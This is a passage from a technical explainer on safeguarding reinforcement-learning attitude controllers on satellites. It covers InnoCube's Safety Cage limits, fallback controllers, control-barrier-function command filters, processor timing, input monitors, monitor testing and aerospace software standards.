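The safeguards need the same analysis, because a command to switch off a controller can also come at the wrong moment. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers should set acceptable rates for missed detections, in which the safeguard lets an unsafe command through, and for false alarms, in which it changes a safe command.

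### InnoCube's Safety Cage

InnoCube's safeguard, the Safety Cage, combines limits that operators can change from the ground with a monitoring module that runs separately from the controller. The module compares sensor readings and actuator states with the limits. If a value is out of bounds, the software switches the controller off and the satellite goes into an idle state, in which it sends no commands to its actuators. It later turns the wheels off to save power, and an operator has to reset the system before the next experiment.

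In the December flights, the wheels about the two broad axes (X and Y) could turn at up to 1,500 revolutions per minute, and the wheel about the long axis (Z) at up to 700. If the satellite and a wheel both start at rest, their momenta must stay equal and opposite, so the satellite's rate is the wheel's inertia times its speed, divided by the satellite's inertia:

X axis: 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ × 157 / 0.0428 = 0.208 rad/s, or about 12 degrees per second

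Z axis: 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ × 73.3 / 0.00985 = 0.423 rad/s, or about 24 degrees per second

The wheel limits therefore keep the satellite below 20 degrees per second about its broad axes, but not about its long axis, where its inertia is small. A separate check on the rotation rate covers the long axis. During the first manoeuvre in October, the long-axis wheel limit was 500 revolutions per minute, which allows only 17 degrees per second. The rate check became essential when that limit was later raised to 700 revolutions per minute.

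The calculation also assumes that the wheels start from rest. If the satellite were not turning but its long-axis wheel was already at full permitted speed, reversing that wheel would leave the satellite turning at 48 degrees per second.

A torque limit gives the monitor time to react. The software capped commands at 100 revolutions per minute per second, or about 0.6 mN·m. At that torque the satellite takes almost six seconds to reach 20 degrees per second about its long axis, rather than less than two at the wheel's full torque. If the monitor checks once per second, like the control loop, the satellite can exceed 20 degrees per second by at most about 3.5 before the monitor switches the controller off.

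Djebko and colleagues also retrained the policy to stay well away from the limit, because without that margin a good policy would often trip the monitor. The new reward subtracts five times the square of any excess over 10 degrees per second, so a policy turning at 15 degrees per second loses 125 points per step, compared with a best possible reward of 21. Hobbs and colleagues similarly distinguish between limits that their aircraft's safety software enforces and "soft" limits that only shape the training.

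Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes, for safety and to save power. This also limited how much momentum the wheels could pick up from disturbances. With one set of magnetorquers cancelling most of the satellite's magnetism, the remaining torque could add at most about 4 mN·m·s in that time, just under what the long-axis wheel holds at its speed limit.

The Safety Cage never had to intervene during the experiments. This is good evidence that the policy stayed within its limits, but the flights did not test whether the Safety Cage would have switched the policy off if it had exceeded them. Operators could test this in orbit at little risk by temporarily lowering the rate limit to, say, 2 degrees per second and commanding an ordinary turn.

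The limits protect the satellite's hardware but not its pointing. A policy stuck at full torque about the X axis would bring the X-axis wheel to its speed limit in 15 seconds. The software would then hold the wheel at that speed while the satellite turned at 12 degrees per second, which is within the rate limit. The satellite could complete about 30 turns before the 15 minutes ran out.

### When switching off is unsafe

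InnoCube can idle safely because the solar panels on its four long sides generate more power than it uses, even while it tumbles. If its total momentum was close to zero before the fault, its rotation also slows as the wheels run down and return their momentum to the body. Any momentum that disturbances have added stays with the satellite.

Many spacecraft do not have this option. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small satellite with solar panels on one side and a constant power use of 15 watts. In one run, its battery started with 7.3 kilojoules and had to keep at least 1 kilojoule. With the panels turned away from the Sun, it would reach that minimum in seven minutes. A telescope could damage its detector by drifting towards the Sun, and a spacecraft close to another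 could collide with it. These spacecraft need a fallback controller that actively brings them to a safe attitude.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A fallback controller is one form of run-time assurance, in which independent software checks the policy's commands and replaces or changes them when necessary. The fallback can be a proportional-derivative (PD) law, which engineers can verify by proof or testing far more easily than a neural network.

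The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm. Suppose a camera must not point within a certain angle of the Sun, and the satellite is turning towards that zone at a rate ω. As in a bang-bang turn, stopping takes an angle of ω²/(2A), where A is the fallback's braking acceleration. The monitor must switch while the remaining angle is still larger than this, with a margin for delay and measurement error. At 10 degrees per second about a broad axis, InnoCube needs about 19 degrees to stop at full wheel torque. The Safety Cage's torque cap, which slows a dangerous spin-up, increases this to 63 degrees. A mission with a keep-out zone could apply the cap only to the policy and let the fallback use full torque.

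Another switching rule uses the energy function V from the PD proof. The monitor can switch to the PD law when V reaches a chosen threshold. V cannot rise under the PD law, so it does not rise above the threshold after the switch. This holds only if the threshold is low enough for the wheels to deliver the torque that the PD law commands, and if the control step is short enough.

After a switch, the fallback can return control to the policy as soon as the danger has passed or keep it for a while. If it returns control quickly, the policy may drive the satellite towards the limit and the fallback bring it back, over and over indefinitely. Engineers call a switch latched if the fallback keeps control until a specified condition is met. On a satellite, that condition could be an operator's command, as with InnoCube's Safety Cage. Until then, the satellite has the fallback's stability.

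### Filtering the commands

A filter makes the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps the spacecraft safe. The designer describes each limit by a function h of the state x that is positive inside the limit and zero on it. For a limit on the rotation rate about one axis,

h = ω_max² − ω²

To keep h from becoming negative, the filter allows only torques u for which

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

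where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit, it may not fall at all, so the craft cannot cross. If some available torque meets this condition in every safe state, h is called a control barrier function.

For the rate limit, ḣ is −2ωu/J. With α(h) = kh and the craft turning in the positive direction, the condition becomes

u/J ≤ k(ω_max² − ω²)/(2ω)

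With a rate limit of 1 degree per second and k set to 1 per second, a spacecraft turning at 0.5 degrees per second may accelerate at up to 0.75 degrees per second squared. At 0.9 degrees per second, it may accelerate at up to about 0.1 degrees per second squared, and at the limit it may only hold its rate or slow down.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise |u − u_policy|² over the available torques, subject to the condition above for every limit

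If the policy's command meets all the conditions, it passes unchanged. The conditions are linear in the torque and the objective is quadratic, so standard solvers run quickly.

A keep-out zone needs one more step, because torque affects the rate at which the pointing angle changes and not the angle itself. If θ is the angle from the camera's line of sight to the Sun and θ_min the smallest permitted angle, then h = θ − θ_min and ḣ = θ̇, which does not contain u. The designer therefore defines

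ψ = θ̇ + k₁(θ − θ_min)

and applies the barrier condition to ψ. Keeping ψ positive limits the speed of approach in proportion to the distance left. With k₁ at 0.1 per second, a camera 10 degrees from the zone may approach it at no more than 1 degree per second.

The theory assumes the filter acts continuously. When a craft is at rest, the rate condition doesn't limit the torque, because ḣ is zero. A craft that can accelerate at 2 degrees per second squared could therefore reach twice the limit of 1 degree per second by the end of a one-second control step. With steps of a tenth of a second and k at 1, it could not exceed the limit. A filter for a slow control loop therefore has to run faster than the policy or predict the state at the end of the step.

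### The attitude-manoeuvre study

McQuinn and colleagues applied such a filter to six constraints at once. Their simulated satellite had to keep a sensor at least 40 degrees from the Sun, an antenna within 90 degrees of the Earth, one side below 10 °C, the battery above its minimum, the rotation rate below 1 degree per second about each axis, and the wheels below about 5,500 revolutions per minute.

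In one example, an aggressive PD controller received commands for two attitudes in turn. Without the filter, the satellite exceeded its rate limit within seconds of each command, and the battery fell below its minimum after about 400 seconds. With the filter, the satellite met every constraint except the one on the antenna. The filter could relax the antenna constraint, with a heavy penalty in the optimisation, whenever the constraints conflicted.

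The team then ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each from random safe states. In 98.32 per cent of them, the satellite broke none of the other five constraints. The other 84 runs are a problem for a method meant to assure safety. In 43 of them, the sensor pointed too close to the Sun, and failures were more common when the wheels started near their speed limits. The failures probably happened because the constraints conflicted. Each barrier function may allow a safe torque on its own, but a wheel near its speed limit may be unable to supply the torque that another constraint requires.

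These conditions were also easier than a real flight with a learned policy. The simulations had no measurement errors or disturbances, and the 5,000 runs had no controller that could push the satellite towards its limits. If the solver found no solution, the filter let the original command through unchanged. That command was zero in these runs, but a saturated policy would command full torque. A flight version should switch to a fallback controller instead.

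In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. They filter commands to enforce constraints that fit the barrier form and switch controllers to enforce others, such as a limit on fuel use.

### Computing time on space processors

A filter is useful only if it finishes within the control step. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* measured computation time for a PPO network that controls a spacecraft's position during an inspection, with six constraints. On a radiation-tolerant processor, the network and a filter of the kind described above together typically took 0.15 milliseconds and never more than 2 milliseconds. A version that also simulates a backup manoeuvre for the next 20 seconds took up to about 10 milliseconds.

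The version designed for long control steps had a much less predictable run time. It predicts the state at the end of the step, which makes the optimisation nonlinear. The solver typically took between 4 and 15 milliseconds, but in some cases it was still running when it reached the 60-second cut-off. A better solver might help, but for now a fast filter with short steps is the safer choice. Either way, the software needs a deadline after which the fallback takes over.

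These times do not apply to every satellite. The radiation-tolerant processor runs at up to 3.6 GHz. InnoCube's microcontroller runs at 40 MHz and needs 38 milliseconds for its policy alone, even though that network has less than a sixth as many weights. A team would have to time the filter on its own flight computer.

### Training with the filter in place

If the filter flies with the policy, it seems natural to train them together. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, did this with PPO for a craft that controls both its position and its attitude while inspecting another. They trained ten policies with a filter and ten without, then tested each in the set-up in which it had trained:

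| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps with a violation | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time to finish, seconds | 3,031 | 3,264 |
| Fuel use, as change in velocity, m/s | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Total torque used, N·m | 0.019 | 0.061 |

The filter helped early in training because it kept the craft from crashing, flying away or running out of power, which gave the policy more time to learn the task. By the end of training, policies with and without the filter completed the inspection. Those with the filter broke far fewer constraints but used 46 per cent more fuel and about three times as much torque.

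The comparison does not show whether training with the filter made the policies safer, because nobody tested them without it. It may not have, since Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues report from an earlier experiment in the same programme that policies come to depend on the filter unless the reward penalises each intervention. Without that penalty, the filter corrects risky commands and training does not discourage the policy from issuing them.

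With SAC, this could also encourage saturation. If the filter reduces every command above 0.1 N·m to 0.1 N·m, commands of 0.2 and 2 N·m have the same effect on the spacecraft. If the replay buffer stores the policy's original commands, the critics learn to assign them the same value, and the policy gets no signal to move away from its limit. Storing the filtered torques instead lets the critics learn the effect of each applied torque but gives them no data on the blocked ones. A penalty on the size of the filter's correction would push the policy toward smaller commands. Engineers can check whether a policy depends on its filter by turning the filter off in simulation.

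### A keep-out zone learned through reward alone

A designer could instead leave out the filter and teach the policy to respect the limits. *Deep reinforcement learning-based spacecraft attitude control with pointing keep-out constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2025) tried this with SAC. The policy first learned to turn the spacecraft with no keep-out zone, then trained with a zone of 15 to 30 degrees in radius placed in the middle of the shortest path. The policy's inputs included the direction of the zone and the distance to its edge.

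The reward subtracts 10 points for every step inside the zone. Outside, the penalty falls quickly with distance, to about 3 points at 1 degree from the edge and 0.03 at 5 degrees. A craft on target gains about 9 points per step. Ignoring the discount, a second inside the zone lowers the total reward about as much as reaching the target a second later. With such a reward, the best policy may cut across the edge of the zone whenever going around it takes too long.

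In 10,000 simulated turns, the craft entered the zone in 2.66 per cent of runs and failed to settle within 100 seconds in another 0.32 per cent. In the rest, it reached its target in 28 seconds on average. Yang and Ben-Larbi conclude that shaping the reward cannot guarantee compliance, and they suggest replacing unsafe commands during training. A larger penalty might reduce the violations, but SAC would still maximise an average that rare violations barely affect.

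### Safe without being stable

A well-designed filter could have prevented entry into the keep-out zone in many of the 266 runs where it occurred, but it would not have helped in the 32 runs that did not settle. Yang and Ben-Larbi found that in these runs the craft got stuck near its starting attitude or on the way to its target, using little torque. A craft that sits still outside the zone breaks no limit, so a filter would pass every command unchanged and leave it there.

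A barrier function guarantees that the craft stays inside a set of safe states. Stability also requires the craft to approach its target, which the barrier conditions do not ensure. If the rate limit is 1 degree per second, a policy that drifts at 0.5 degrees per second would drift just as fast with the filter on.

The filter can make the craft get stuck where it otherwise would not. If the target lies on the far side of a keep-out zone and the policy always takes the shortest rotation, the craft stops at the edge of the zone and stays there, because the policy keeps commanding torque toward the target and the filter keeps cancelling it.

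A designer can try to add stability to the filter with the energy function from the PD proof. For some positive k, the filter would then also require

ω·(cε + τ) ≤ −k|ω|²

which makes V fall whenever the craft is turning. This condition is linear in the torque, so it fits into the same optimisation. But when the craft is at rest, both sides are zero and any torque passes, including none. The condition would therefore stop a growing rotation but could leave a motionless craft at the wrong attitude. Such a craft needs a timer that hands control to the fallback if the pointing error has not fallen by a set amount within a set time.

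### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and persistent saturation

A further safeguard is to check whether the policy's inputs resemble those in training. The simplest monitor stores the range of each input and reports any value outside it. This misses impossible combinations of ordinary values, such as those that a dead wheel produces. A common remedy is to measure how far the whole input vector x lies from the training data:

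d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

μ is the average training input and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together. A large d means the combination of input values was rare in training, even if each value was common.

A physics-based check is easier to interpret for a wheel fault. At InnoCube's torque cap, one second of torque about a broad axis should change the rotation rate by 0.8 degrees per second. That is about 40 times the typical noise in the difference between two gyroscope readings, so a dead wheel is obvious after one step. At the smallest torque the wheel can deliver, the expected change is about as large as the noise, so the monitor would need several seconds of steady torque to detect the fault.

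A policy can succeed on inputs it never met in training. InnoCube's policy reached its target when the wheels started up to 20 seconds late, although no such delay occurred in training. A monitor that stopped the controller at the first mismatch would have ended successful experiments. The monitor could instead wait until the fault had lasted longer than a normal start, provided the craft stayed within its other limits.

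The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If a monitor checks once per second and each check has a false-alarm probability of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 15-minute experiment is 59 per cent. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces this to less than one in a million if the errors are independent, and delays a real alarm by only two seconds. It would not prevent false alarms caused by a constant gyroscope bias, which affects every reading.

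A timer alone can't reliably distinguish persistent saturation from a bang-bang turn, which also uses full torque. A better monitor compares the angle left to the target with the stopping angle. If the stopping angle is larger and the policy is still accelerating the craft towards the target, the craft will overshoot. One overshoot may be harmless, but the monitor should switch to the fallback controller if the craft overshoots repeatedly, or if full torque continues after the craft should have settled.

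Before flight, engineers can test these monitors in four ways:

1. *Normal flights.* They run the monitors on thousands of successful simulated flights with realistic noise and count the false alarms.
2. *Injected faults.* They freeze a sensor, stop a wheel, reverse the sign of a torque or add a gyroscope bias, and count how often the monitors miss the fault. If 2,995 independent tests produce no miss, the miss rate for those faults is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.
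3. *Bad policies.* They replace the policy with saved networks from failed training runs, including some that drift and some that saturate. These are more realistic than invented faults, and a training campaign produces them for free.
4. *Recovery.* After each alarm, they continue the simulation with the fallback controller and check that it brings the craft to a safe attitude. An alarm that comes too late for recovery counts as a miss.

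The engineers then repeat some of the faults on the flight electronics to measure the time between each fault and the last unsafe command.

### Handbooks and standards

Djebko and colleagues report that InnoCube's team took its failure analysis and the idea of a safety cage from the European space handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A (2024). Handbooks in this series give guidance rather than binding requirements. A team that takes this approach would need to show which failure each limit addresses, how the limit was calculated, and that the monitor enforces it.

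Aviation has older and stricter rules for software. Under DO-178C (2011), developers trace each requirement through the code to a test, and for the most critical software they also show that the tests have exercised the code's structure. Such coverage is weak evidence for a neural network, because a single input can run almost every line of its code without showing how the network responds to any other input. The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 covers an alternative in which developers surround a complex function with a monitor and a recovery function that they can verify by conventional means.

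For the formation-flight test, Hobbs and colleagues are using their hazard analysis to build an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. On InnoCube, the claim that the satellite will not spin much faster than 20 degrees per second would depend on the wheel-speed calculation for the broad axes. For the long axis, it would also need a test showing that the rate monitor switches the controller off.
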